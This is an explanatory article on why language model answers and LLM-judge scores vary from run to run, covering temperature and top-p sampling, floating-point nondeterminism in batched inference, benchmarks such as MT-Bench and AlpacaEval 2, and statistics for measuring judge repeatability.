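# Sampling variance in language model outputs and the scoring of answers without a reference

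## Why can the same prompt receive a different score each time?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting what is likely to come next from the text so far. Companies and researchers compare models by giving each one a fixed set of prompts, scoring the answers and averaging the scores. A published set of prompts is called a benchmark. If a prompt has a known correct answer, a short script can score the response. Much of what people ask a chatbot for, such as a condolence letter or a travel plan, has no single correct answer, so evaluators have a judge, usually another language model, score the response. Researchers call this reference-free scoring because the judge has no reference answer to compare with.

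A model that receives the same prompt twice will usually write two different answers, and a judge may rate them differently. The judge may also change its rating when it scores the same answer a second time. Part of any benchmark result is therefore due to chance. To see where chance affects the result, we can follow one prompt, "Write a short note to a neighbour whose dog barks at night", from the model to the score.

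### How the model writes an answer

A model builds its answer from tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The vocabulary is fixed and typically holds tens or hundreds of thousands of them, according to Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from run to run. At each position in the text the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called the softmax then turns the raw scores into probabilities:

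pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the raw score of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. T is the temperature, which the person running the model can usually set. To keep the arithmetic small, suppose the note to the neighbour can open with only three tokens.

| Opening token | Raw score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hi | 2 | 0.665 | 0.867 |
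| Dear | 1 | 0.245 | 0.117 |
| I | 0 | 0.090 | 0.016 |

At T = 1 the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00. They add up to 11.11, and dividing each by that total gives the third column. At T = 0.5 the raw scores double to 4, 2 and 0. The exponentials become 54.60, 7.39 and 1.00, and the one for "Hi" makes up most of their total. Lowering the temperature keeps the ranking of the tokens and widens the gaps between their scaled scores.

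The software then generates a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose part of that interval contains the number. At T = 1, a number below 0.665 gives "Hi", one between 0.665 and 0.910 gives "Dear", and a higher one gives "I". The software appends the token to the text, the model computes new raw scores for the next position, and the cycle repeats until the answer ends.

Two runs would agree on the opening token about 51% of the time at T = 1 and about 77% of the time at T = 0.5. If each of the first twenty positions offered the same odds, two runs would still match after twenty tokens about once in 210 attempts at the lower temperature, and about once in 700,000 at the higher. Real text is less scattered, since at many positions one token holds nearly all the probability. But answers often run to hundreds of tokens, and a single different draw makes a different text.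 (Setting T to zero, which software treats as an instruction to take the top token every time, removes the draw but in practice not all of the variation.)

Sampling with temperature alone leaves every token in the vocabulary some chance of being picked, and the small probabilities of tens of thousands of unlikely tokens add up. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) studied this problem in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. Text sampled from the full distribution drifted into nonsense, while searching for the most probable text produced loops of the same phrase. They proposed nucleus sampling, now better known as top-p sampling, which keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, discards the rest, and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one.

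The size of that set changes from position to position. Holtzman and colleagues found that it usually contains between one and a thousand candidates. If p = 0.85 in the example, the set at T = 1 holds "Hi" and "Dear", with rescaled probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. At T = 0.5, "Hi" passes the threshold alone, so this step is no longer random. An evaluation report that gives the temperature but omits top-p therefore describes only part of how much its answers could vary.

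Many random draws hardly affect the text, and a note that opens with "Hello" instead of "Hi" may be otherwise identical. Other draws change the content of what follows, because the model computes all later probabilities from the text so far. "Hi" might lead to six friendly lines and an offer to talk, while "Dear" might lead to a formal letter that cites the local noise rules. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) proposes that texts contain individual "forking tokens", where swapping one token for another probable one changes the outcome, while most swaps change only the wording. Its example is a story in which the model draws "hotel" instead of "spaceship".

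The effect is easier to see in arithmetic, where a different token can change whether an answer is marked correct. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) gives examples from GSM8K, a set of school word problems with an answer key. It compares Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, with a version that the researchers altered to favor tokens that are common in general less strongly. Both versions chose their most probable token at every step. In one problem, the two solutions are identical through "There are 4 friends". The original model then writes a comma and leaves the birthday host out of the count, while the altered version writes "invited", counts the host and gets the right answer. The original model already ranked the better continuation second or third, so ordinary sampling could have picked it. The paper presents these cases as illustrations and does not claim to have shown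 that the single token caused the error.

### How the judge turns an answer into a score

Evaluators use three main formats. In pointwise scoring, the judge sees one answer and gives it a number. Shown the friendly note, a judge might write that it is polite but proposes no next step, and give it 7 out of 10. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains an early and much-copied pointwise prompt. The judge must consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, give a brief explanation, and then rate the answer from 1 to 10. A more recent version, in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026), limits the judge to one criterion per call and requires written reasoning before the number.

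In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers to the same prompt and names the better one or calls a tie. If answer A is the friendly note and answer B is the formal letter, the judge might reply "A". Zheng and colleagues expected this format to detect small differences that pointwise scoring misses, and to give more stable results when evaluators change the judge model. The number of pairs grows faster than the number of models. Six models make 15 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. Many benchmarks avoid this growth by comparing every model with one fixed baseline.

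Pairwise verdicts also depend on which answer comes first. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each of a set of questions twice at temperature 0.7, then asked three judge models to compare the two answers in both orders. GPT-4, the most consistent of the three, gave the same verdict in both orders in 65% of cases. The test was hard because two answers from the same model are often about equally good. A common precaution is to call the judge twice with the order swapped and count a win only when both verdicts agree. Repeating the call in the same order would not help, because a bias toward the first position would affect every call.

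A rubric checklist replaces the overall impression with yes/no questions. For the neighbour's note, these could be whether it mentions the barking at night, is polite, proposes a next step and is under 100 words. Three yeses out of four give a score of 0.75. *HelpSteer2* (2024), a dataset of model answers rated by people, used something similar. Its annotators ticked boxes for faults such as incorrect information, missing key information or contradictions, alongside their ratings on five-point scales. With a checklist, the grader's general mood has less effect on the score, but deciding whether the note is polite still takes judgement, and whoever writes the questions has decided in advance what counts.

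When a language model is the judge, the software samples its verdict token by token from the probabilities the model computes, just as it did for the answer. An early word in the judge's explanation, such as "warm" or "casual", can make a higher or lower mark more likely. The score therefore depends on two random steps, sampling the answer and then sampling a verdict on that answer.

### MT-Bench, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard

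Zheng and colleagues built MT-Bench, one of three benchmarks that account for much of the research on reference-free scoring. It has 80 two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, mathematics, coding, science and technology, and the humanities and social sciences. In one writing question, the model must write a blog post about a trip to Hawaii and then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with A. In the standard pointwise version, GPT-4 rates each turn from 1 to 10, and a model's score is the average of the 160 ratings.

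MT-Bench scores only some of its answers without a reference. For the 30 questions on reasoning, mathematics and coding, the judge also receives a reference answer that a language model wrote beforehand. These references need checking too, because *HelpSteer2* reports that 13 of the 30 were wrong.

AlpacaEval 2 compares a model's answers to 805 single-turn instructions with baseline answers from GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4 Turbo is also the judge, and returns the probability that it prefers the tested model's answer. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, and the baseline scores 50% against itself by construction. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed how easily answer length changes the win rate. When GPT-4 Turbo was told to be concise, its win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9%. When it was told to give as much detail as possible,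 the rate rose to 64.3%. The paper's correction fits a logistic regression that predicts the verdict from the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction, then sets the length difference to zero. The corrected win rates were 41.9% for the concise answers and 51.6% for the detailed ones.

Arena-Hard draws its prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. An automated pipeline selects demanding prompts using seven criteria, such as whether they need specialist knowledge. The first release had 500 prompts, and a judge compares each answer with a baseline model's answer. Version 2.0 has 500 new hard prompts and 250 creative writing prompts, and uses GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 as judges, according to SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto by lmarena*.

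### What the missing reference changes

Zheng and colleagues used a math problem in which someone buys five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45. The total is $280, and a script with that number in its answer key can mark any solution. Answers that differ in length, tone or the order in which they add the prices all get the same score if they reach $280. Variation between answers therefore affects the score only when it changes the final number.

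Without the key, the judge loses that protection. When asked to compare two answers to the sum, $115 and $295, GPT-4 declared $295 correct and wrote out a calculation that arrived at it. When asked to solve the problem by itself, it got $280. On ten mathematics questions, each judged in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 cases. The failures fell to 3 of 20 when the researchers had it solve each problem separately first and included that solution in the judge's prompt as a reference. The sample is small and today's models would hardly ever get such sums wrong, but the comparison isolates the benefit of giving the judge a fixed solution that the answers being judged can't influence. Nobody can write a reference that would serve the same purpose for the note to the neighbour, because many quite different notes would be good.

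Without a reference answer, a response's wording, length and emphasis can all affect its score. Zheng and colleagues tested this by taking 23 answers that contained a numbered list and adding a rephrased copy of the list to each. The padding added no information, so marking against an answer key would have given both versions the same score. Two of their judges, Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5, each rated the padded version better in 91.3% of cases, while GPT-4 did so in 8.7%.

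A model used as a grader also adds randomness, unlike a script that looks for "280", which returns the same result every time it checks the same answer. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) tested three judge models on MT-Bench comparisons. The most consistent of them gave the same verdict in three identical runs only 61.3% of the time.

If the note receives a 7 on Monday and a 6 on Tuesday, there is no reference answer to check which score is right. Evaluators usually use human votes as an outside standard, but people disagree too. Zheng and colleagues found that on first-turn MT-Bench questions, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85% of the time and the experts agreed with each other 81% of the time.

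### The expected score

If no single score is the correct one, an evaluation needs some other target. The usual choice is the expected score: the average that would come out if the model answered the prompt an unlimited number of times and the judge scored every answer an unlimited number of times. In symbols,

μ(x) = E over answers y [ E over judge calls j [ s(x, y, j) ] ]

where x is the prompt, y an answer that the model might write, j one call to the judge and s the resulting score. E stands for the average over all possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The target for a whole benchmark is the average of μ(x) over its prompts. The definition covers pairwise comparison too. Let s be 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and μ(x) becomes the chance of winning, with half credit for ties.

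Dubois and colleagues define the AlpacaEval win rate as the expected verdict of a judge that may itself be random. They take this expectation over instructions, but the benchmark collects only one answer per instruction from the tested model, so the score still depends on which answers the model happened to sample.

By definition, the expected score depends on the temperature, the top-p setting, the judge model and the judge's instructions. An evaluator who changes one of them is measuring a different quantity, and more data will not reconcile the two results. The expected score also includes the judge's biases, so if a judge adds a point for length, the average over unlimited samples includes that point.

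A single answer is one draw from the distribution behind μ(x). Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) measured how much such answers vary in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*. They gave 12 models ten versions of a prompt asking for uses of a plastic bottle and ran each version 100 times per model. An automated scorer rated the originality of the ideas from 1 to 5 without an answer key. Differences between runs of the same model on the same prompt made up about 11% of the variance in originality and about 34% of the variance in the number of ideas. The 12 models differed a great deal from one another, and the same variation between runs would make up a larger share of the total among closely matched models. Haase and colleagues warn that a study with one answer per prompt can mistake this variation for an effect of the prompt or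 the model.

A small invented table introduces the statistics. In it, one model answers four prompts three times each, and a judge scores every answer once from 1 to 10.

| Prompt | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note to a neighbour | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Why the sky is blue, for a child | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Poem about a closed factory | 7 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
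| Three days in Lisbon | 8 | 8 | 5 | 7 | 3 |

The mean score over all four prompts is 7. An evaluator who had collected only one answer per prompt would have reported a mean of 7.75 from the first column, 6.5 from the second or 6.75 from the third.

Variance measures how far scores lie from their mean. For the poem, the distances are 2, −2 and 0, and their squares add up to 8. Dividing by two, one less than the number of scores, gives a variance of 4. Subtracting one corrects for measuring the distances from a mean calculated from the same scores. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, here 2, and is in the same units as the scores. Three scores give only a rough estimate of the variance, so the variance of zero for the blue sky does not mean that the model would earn a 9 every time.

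The standard error is the typical distance between an estimated average and the average that unlimited data would give. For independent scores, it equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of scores. The poem's scores have a standard deviation of 2, so the standard error for three answers is 2/√3, or about 1.15, which leaves the poem's expected score quite uncertain.

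The standard error for the whole benchmark depends on what the evaluator wants to know. If the four prompts represent a larger population of similar prompts, the relevant spread is that of the four prompt means, 7, 9, 5 and 7. Their variance is 2.67, so the standard error is √(2.67/4), about 0.82. If only these four prompts matter, the uncertainty comes only from the variation within each row. Dividing each row's variance by three, adding the results, taking the square root and dividing by four gives about 0.41. More answers per prompt would push the 0.41 towards zero but would reduce the 0.82 much less, because it mostly reflects how different the prompts are. Treating the twelve scores as independent observations gives 0.55, which is too small for the larger population because three answers to one prompt share whatever makes that prompt easy or hard.

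Each score in the table comes from one answer and one judge call, so the poem's variance of 4 could mean that the model wrote three poems of uneven quality, or that the judge would have given equally varied scores to a single poem. Distinguishing between these explanations would require having the judge score the same poem more than once.

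## Does setting the temperature to zero remove the variation?

Models on shared servers still give different answers to the same prompt at temperature zero. At this setting, the software takes the top token at every position (greedy decoding), so identical raw scores would produce identical text. But the raw scores differ slightly from run to run, even though the model's weights stay the same. Engineers can now eliminate those differences with some loss of speed, but identical answers do not necessarily bring an evaluation closer to the expected score.

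### Why the raw scores change

Computers store a model's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits, so the order of addition can change the sum. Suppose a format keeps three digits and a program adds 1230, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, 1230 + 4 is 1234, which rounds to 1230, and adding the second 4 gives 1230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1230 + 8 rounds to 1240. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in bfloat16, a 16-bit format commonly used to run models. Adding 0.0016 to 0.0027 and then adding 1 gives about 1.0078, while adding 0.0016 to 1 and then adding 0.0027 gives exactly 1. In FP32, a 32-bit format, both orders give the same result.

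Each raw score comes from many long sums, so its last digits depend on the order of addition. The small programs that carry out a model's operations on a graphics processor (GPU), called kernels, add in a fixed order as long as the input has the same dimensions. A GPU that multiplies the same two matrices 1,000 times returns the same result every time, down to the last bit. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He rejected the common explanation that the order changes because a GPU runs many calculations at once and they finish in an unpredictable sequence. Yuan and colleagues give that explanation.

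The dimensions change because servers process requests from several users in batches to make better use of the hardware. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with a kernel that adds four numbers per request on two processing units. If one request arrives alone, the kernel splits it between the units and computes (a + b) + (c + d). If four requests arrive together, each unit handles whole requests and adds a + b + c + d from left to right. Both methods are correct, but they can round differently. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which a user can neither see nor control. If all the server's traffic repeated exactly, its outputs would too, but to any single user the variation looks random.

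### From a rounding difference to a different answer

A change in the last digits usually has no effect, because the top token leads by a wide margin. When two tokens are nearly tied, it can change which one is chosen. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run of the same prompt, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Greedy decoding selected "know" in the first run and "have" in the second, and the answers diverged from there.

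Such flips are rare for any one token but more likely to occur somewhere in a long answer. *MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) compared batched runs of five open models with a fixed reference run, counting only positions before the two texts first differed. Batching changed between 0.3% and 1.3% of tokens on mathematics and coding prompts. The rate for Llama-3.1-8B on one mathematics set was 0.48%. If flips were independent, a 300-token answer at that rate would be unchanged only about 24% of the time.

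*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) reports 62 flips in 32,640 positions in a small Qwen model, all where the top two raw scores were less than 0.05 apart. If there were only two candidates, their probabilities would be about 51% and 49%, or closer. Open-ended writing may well contain more of these near-ties than mathematics does, since a sentence in a letter can often continue in several equally good ways.

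In his main experiment, Horace He asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 outputs began with the same 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 outputs were identical.

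The experiment counted different texts but did not score them, so it does not show how much their quality varied. Yuan and colleagues measured how much scores varied on benchmarks with answer keys. They ran models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is a small model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. In bfloat16, its accuracy on AIME'24 had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 setups, which is nearly three of the set's 30 competition problems. On the larger MATH500 set, the standard deviation was 1.04 points. In FP32, the two figures fell to zero and 0.12 points. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which does not write out long reasoning, had a standard deviation of only 1.71 points on AIME'24 in bfloat16.

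The same study ran the reasoning model at temperature 0.7 and averaged several answers per problem. On AIME'24, the standard deviation across six setups was 1.72 points with 16 answers per problem and 0.37 with 64. The authors attribute most of this remaining variation to numerical precision. That is doubtful for the average of 64, because the more precise FP32 format had a larger standard deviation there, 0.74. Ordinary sampling noise could explain much of both figures. Averaging many random answers still made the result far more stable than a single greedy run in bfloat16.

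### What identical output costs

Horace He's batch-invariant kernels slowed generation considerably. Generating 1,000 short answers from an 8-billion-parameter model took 26 seconds with standard vLLM, a widely used serving program. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and improving one kernel reduced that to 42 seconds, which is 61.5% longer than standard vLLM. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34.35% for SGLang, another serving program, though on different workloads.

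Later systems avoid running every calculation through the slower kernels. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) generates tokens in the usual fast way and then recomputes them in blocks of fixed size. If the two versions disagree, it discards everything after the last matching token and continues from the recomputed version. It checks only the requests that need identical output. In one test, ten ordinary requests shared a server with one that needed determinism. SGLang's deterministic mode produced 415 tokens per second and LLM-42 produced 911, compared with 931 on a server with no determinism.

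MarginGate checks only positions where the top two raw scores are close. It restored identical text on Llama-3.1-8B by checking 18.56% of positions and on Qwen2.5-14B by checking 15.05%. A reasoning model with more near-ties needed checks at about half of its positions.

CoRun keeps the fast kernels and holds the batch size constant instead. It processes each prompt alone, then pads every batch to a fixed size with dummy entries while generating the answers. Zhao and colleagues measured 15% to 324% more throughput than with batch-invariant kernels. The method suits large evaluation runs, where real requests fill most of the slots, but wastes much of its computation when only a few requests are active. It also guarantees the same text only if the hardware, software and number format stay the same, so a second laboratory with different GPUs could still get different text.

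### Would identical answers make a better evaluation?

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) argues that evaluators should not lower the temperature to reduce noise. He distinguishes prompt variance, which is how much expected scores differ between prompts, from answer variance, which is how much scores differ between answers to the same prompt. Collecting more answers per prompt reduces only the noise from answer variance.

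His example is a true/false test with one-token answers, scored 1 or 0 against a key. At temperature 1, the model's probability p of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across prompts, so its variance is 1/12. The answer variance for each prompt is p(1 − p), which averages 1/6 over all prompts. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more probable answer, so every prompt with p above 0.5 scores 1 and every other prompt scores 0. This removes the answer variance but raises the variance of the expected scores from 1/12 to 1/4, because half of them are now 0 and half are 1.

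| Variance per prompt | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Between prompts | 1/12 | 1/4 |
| Between answers, on average | 1/6 | 0 |
| Total with one answer per prompt | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Total with four answers per prompt | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Total with unlimited answers | 1/12 | 1/4 |

Setting the temperature to zero doesn't make a score more precise when the model answers each prompt once. If the model answers each prompt several times, the score is less precise than at temperature 1, because repeating a greedy answer adds no information. On 100 prompts, the standard error at temperature zero is 5 percentage points no matter how many times the model answers each one. At temperature 1, it is 3.5 points with four answers per prompt and approaches 2.9 as the number of answers grows.

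In that example the average score is 1/2 at both temperatures, but in Miller's second example, the average changes too. If the probability p of a correct answer is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1 across prompts, the mean score at temperature 1 is 2/3. At temperature zero, the three-quarters of prompts with p above 0.5 all score 1 and the rest score 0, so the mean rises to 3/4 even though only the temperature has changed. The variance between prompts rises from 1/27 to 3/16, about fivefold.

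The threefold and fivefold increases come from these invented distributions. Long answers scored on a ten-point scale would give different increases, possibly much smaller ones. The argument about variance also assumes that the prompts stand for a larger population. If only these exact prompts matter, a deterministic greedy run has no sampling error. The shift in the mean is a problem in both cases, because the greedy run measures the model at temperature zero.

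The same shift can occur without an answer key. In the earlier example of a note to a neighbour, the model opened with "Hi" 66.5% of the time at temperature 1. Suppose a judge gives every note that opens with "Hi" an 8 and every other note a 5. The expected score at temperature 1 is 7.0, but greedy decoding always starts with "Hi" and so always scores 8. That score is repeatable, but it is a point too high if people will use the model at temperature 1. It is the right score if they will use the model at temperature zero, and Miller makes an exception for evaluators who want to study a model at that setting.

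### Fixed seeds and the case for determinism

An evaluator can also keep the temperature above zero and fix the seed, the number that starts the pseudo-random sequence, so that the software draws the same random numbers each time. On an ordinary server this does not guarantee the same text, because rounding can still shift the boundaries between the intervals assigned to tokens. If "Hi" covers the interval up to 0.665 in one run and up to 0.664 in the next, a draw of 0.6645 starts the reply with "Hi" only in the first run. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, found that such shifts are largest for tokens with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9. SGLang's deterministic mode and CoRun control both the rounding and the random draws by combining stable raw scores with a separate seed for each request.

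Even then, a fixed seed only makes one draw repeatable. An evaluator who saw only the first column of the earlier four-prompt table would get 7.75 on every run and have no sign that other answers would have scored lower. A list of different seeds avoids this, because each answer is repeatable and the set still samples the model's range of answers.

*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) objects more broadly to determinism as a default. It distinguishes identical text, a stable distribution of answers and a stable meaning, and argues that evaluators should usually aim for the last two. One reason it gives is that a single greedy run may miss a harmful answer that appears only occasionally under sampling. But it accepts that identical text is very useful for debugging, regression tests and some audits.

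Some tasks require reproducing a particular answer. Gond and colleagues say that evaluation runs, safety audits and regression tests require bit-for-bit reproducibility, and *DeepSeek V4 Infra* (2026) gives debugging and consistent post-training as reasons for building batch-invariant kernels into that model's software. An auditor who wants to know why a model gave a certain answer needs to produce that answer again. If a programmer changes the serving software and the output changes too, deterministic serving rules out other users' traffic as the cause. These uses are a reason to make each sampled answer in an evaluation reproducible, which is compatible with Miller's advice to sample several answers.

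### When stability is only apparent

Some services do not let the evaluator set the temperature. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, Claude Sonnet 5 no longer accepts a temperature, and OpenRouter, a gateway that passes requests on to many models, silently ignores the setting, so a request for temperature zero succeeds but has no effect. Anthropic's own service returns an error for any non-default value, according to company documentation quoted in TMS Software's *Add support to Claude sonnet-5 model*. In *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users report a similar error for GPT-5 at any temperature other than 1. Braintrust, which makes evaluation software, advises sending a temperature to GPT-5.1 and later models only when their reasoning is switched off. An evaluation log that lists "temperature 0" may therefore show a setting that was requested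 but never applied.

Testing only one input length can also make a server look deterministic when it isn't. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batching changed the gap between the top two raw scores at more than half of all positions when the input was 256 tokens long, and at none when it was 512 tokens long. The kernels happened to use the same order of addition at the longer length.

In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) measured how consistently judges score the same answer by sending each request three times through a gateway. Initially, the repeats were byte-identical in 99.8% of cases, and the estimated judge noise was zero. The gateway had stored the first reply and returned copies of it, so the judge had not scored the answer again. Anand discovered this from the identifiers logged for every response. Judges can change their verdicts even at temperature zero, so perfect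 agreement between repeated calls is a reason to check for caching. Anand recommends that papers state whether their evaluations went through a service that stores replies.

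## How often does a judge change its verdict on the same answer?

To isolate judge noise, researchers keep the answers fixed and repeat only the judging. Any change in the verdict then comes from the judge or from the software that runs it. In published experiments, the chance that two such runs disagree ranges from about one in a thousand to more than one in four. The rates vary partly because the judges and tasks differ, and partly because the studies count changes in different ways.

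### Measures of repeatability

Suppose a judge compares the friendly note to the neighbour (A) with the formal letter (B) ten times and returns A, A, B, A, tie, A, A, B, A, A. The most common verdict is A, with seven votes. Three of the ten verdicts differ from it, so the flip rate is 30%.

Another way to count is by how often two runs disagree. Ten runs form 45 pairs. Of these, 21 match on A and one matches on B, so the other 23 (51%) disagree. Papers use "flip rate" for both quantities, so it helps to call the second one the disagreement rate. If a judge has only two possible verdicts and gives the rarer one with probability f, its flip rate is f and its disagreement rate is 2f(1 − f), which is nearly twice as large when f is small.

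A conditional flip rate excludes comparisons on which the judge always gave the same verdict. If a judge is consistent on nine comparisons and returns the verdicts above on a tenth, its disagreement rate averages 5.1% over all ten, but its conditional flip rate is 51%.

Krippendorff's alpha corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement between repeated verdicts on the same item and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if all the verdicts were shuffled among the items. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and researchers often treat 0.8 as the threshold for good reliability. Alpha can be low even when raw agreement is high. If a judge gives one of two labels 95% of the time, two unrelated runs would agree on 90.5% of items, so an observed agreement of 90% gives an alpha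 of 1 − 0.10/0.095, or about −0.05. Alpha can also weight disagreements by size, so that a change from A to a tie counts for less than a change from A to B.

For numerical scores, the usual statistic is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance in scores that comes from stable differences between answers. If the answers' average scores have a variance of 4 and repeated scores of the same answer have a variance of 1, the ICC is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. The same judge would get a lower ICC on a set of answers that were all about equally good.

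### Fifty verdicts on each question

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, on 29 questions from ten categories, including writing, coding and ethics. For each question, each judge compared the same two answers, one from GPT-4o-mini and one from GPT-4o, 50 times at temperature 1. The mean flip rate was 13.3% for GPT-4o-mini, 13.9% for GPT-4.1-mini and 13.6% overall.

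Few questions were close to that average. The median flip rates were only 4% and 6%. According to the paper's per-question tables, GPT-4o-mini never changed its verdict on 11 questions and GPT-4.1-mini on 14 (the paper's summary gives 8 and 10). But each judge had eight questions with a flip rate above 20%. The highest rate, 56%, came from a reasoning question on which the most common verdict, a tie, got 44% of the votes. With three possible verdicts, a flip rate can reach 67%, though Yagubyan describes the 56% as worse than a coin toss.

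The judges also scored each answer 50 times on a scale from 1 to 10. The ICC was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini. Repeated scores of the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, so a single 8 for one answer and a single 9 for another are weak evidence that the second is better. The low ICCs also reflect the choice of answers, whose scores averaged 9.3 and 9.4. If the variance between answers had been higher, at 4, the same noise would have given an ICC of 0.92.

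Yagubyan deliberately chose closely matched answers and calls the design a stress test, so 13.6% is probably too high for comparisons with a clear winner. Both judges are also small models from one company. Yagubyan randomised the order of the two answers from trial to trial, so a judge that always picked the first answer would have a flip rate near 50% with no randomness of its own. The paper uses "A" both for the answer shown first and for GPT-4o-mini's answer, so its finding that GPT-4o-mini favours the first position could instead reflect the model's preference for its own answers.

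A second experiment, with the temperature at zero and ten trials per question, helps to separate these effects. The mean flip rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. If the order was still random, as the description implies, ordinary sampling caused most of GPT-4o-mini's earlier flips. GPT-4.1-mini's flip rate fell by less than half, and order effects may account for some of the remaining flips.

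### Differences between tasks and criteria

The three judges Haldar and Hockenmaier ran on MT-Bench were open models sampled at temperature 0.6. The same judges also decided whether summaries in SummaC, a collection of datasets, were consistent with their sources. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha across three runs of each judge.

| Judge | SummaC | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.27 |
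| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 0.56 |

All three judges were less consistent when choosing the better of two conversations than when checking a summary against its source. Consistency also varied by criterion. On SummEval, where judges rate summaries from 1 to 5, DeepSeek and Qwen were fairly consistent on coherence and factual consistency, but all three judges had low alphas for fluency. Alpha may exaggerate this difference, because if nearly every summary gets the same fluency score, chance agreement is high and a few changed scores lower alpha sharply.

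Adding worked examples to the prompt did not help, and neither did asking the judge to think step by step. Qwen's alpha on SummaC stayed between 0.78 and 0.79 in every version.

### Ten reruns at temperature zero

In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran a much larger experiment with the temperature at zero. Ten models each answered the prompts of Arena-Hard, AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench once, and four judges then scored the stored answers ten times. The main judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the others were Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All four ran on Google's cloud platform, which reported no change in any judge's model version during the experiment. The baseline's answer always came first, so changes of order could not cause changes in verdict.

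| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench, first turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 0.74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | not completed | 14.71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% | 5.39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% | 12.15% |

The table shows how often pairs of runs disagreed. On MT-Bench the judge scores each answer with a number, so Ayyagari counted how often two runs disagreed about which of two models scored higher, or whether they tied. The table leaves out the second turns because the judges saw them without the first turn, which made the scores less stable.

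Gemini gave different verdicts across runs on 12.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons, and on those, 39.6% of run pairs disagreed. Multiplying the two gives the 4.94% in the table. On the pairwise benchmarks, the disagreement rate within such comparisons was between 34% and 40% for every judge, even though the overall rates differed about fortyfold. The judges therefore differed much more in how often their verdicts changed than in how evenly those verdicts split.

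A conditional rate of 40% sounds worse than it is, because it leaves out every comparison on which all ten runs agreed. If just one run differs from the other nine, 9 of the 45 pairs of runs disagree, so the rate for any included comparison is at least 20%. If every split from 1–9 to 9–1 were equally common, the average would be 41%. Still, only 26% of the comparisons on which Gemini's verdict changed had a single differing run, and the rest were more evenly divided.

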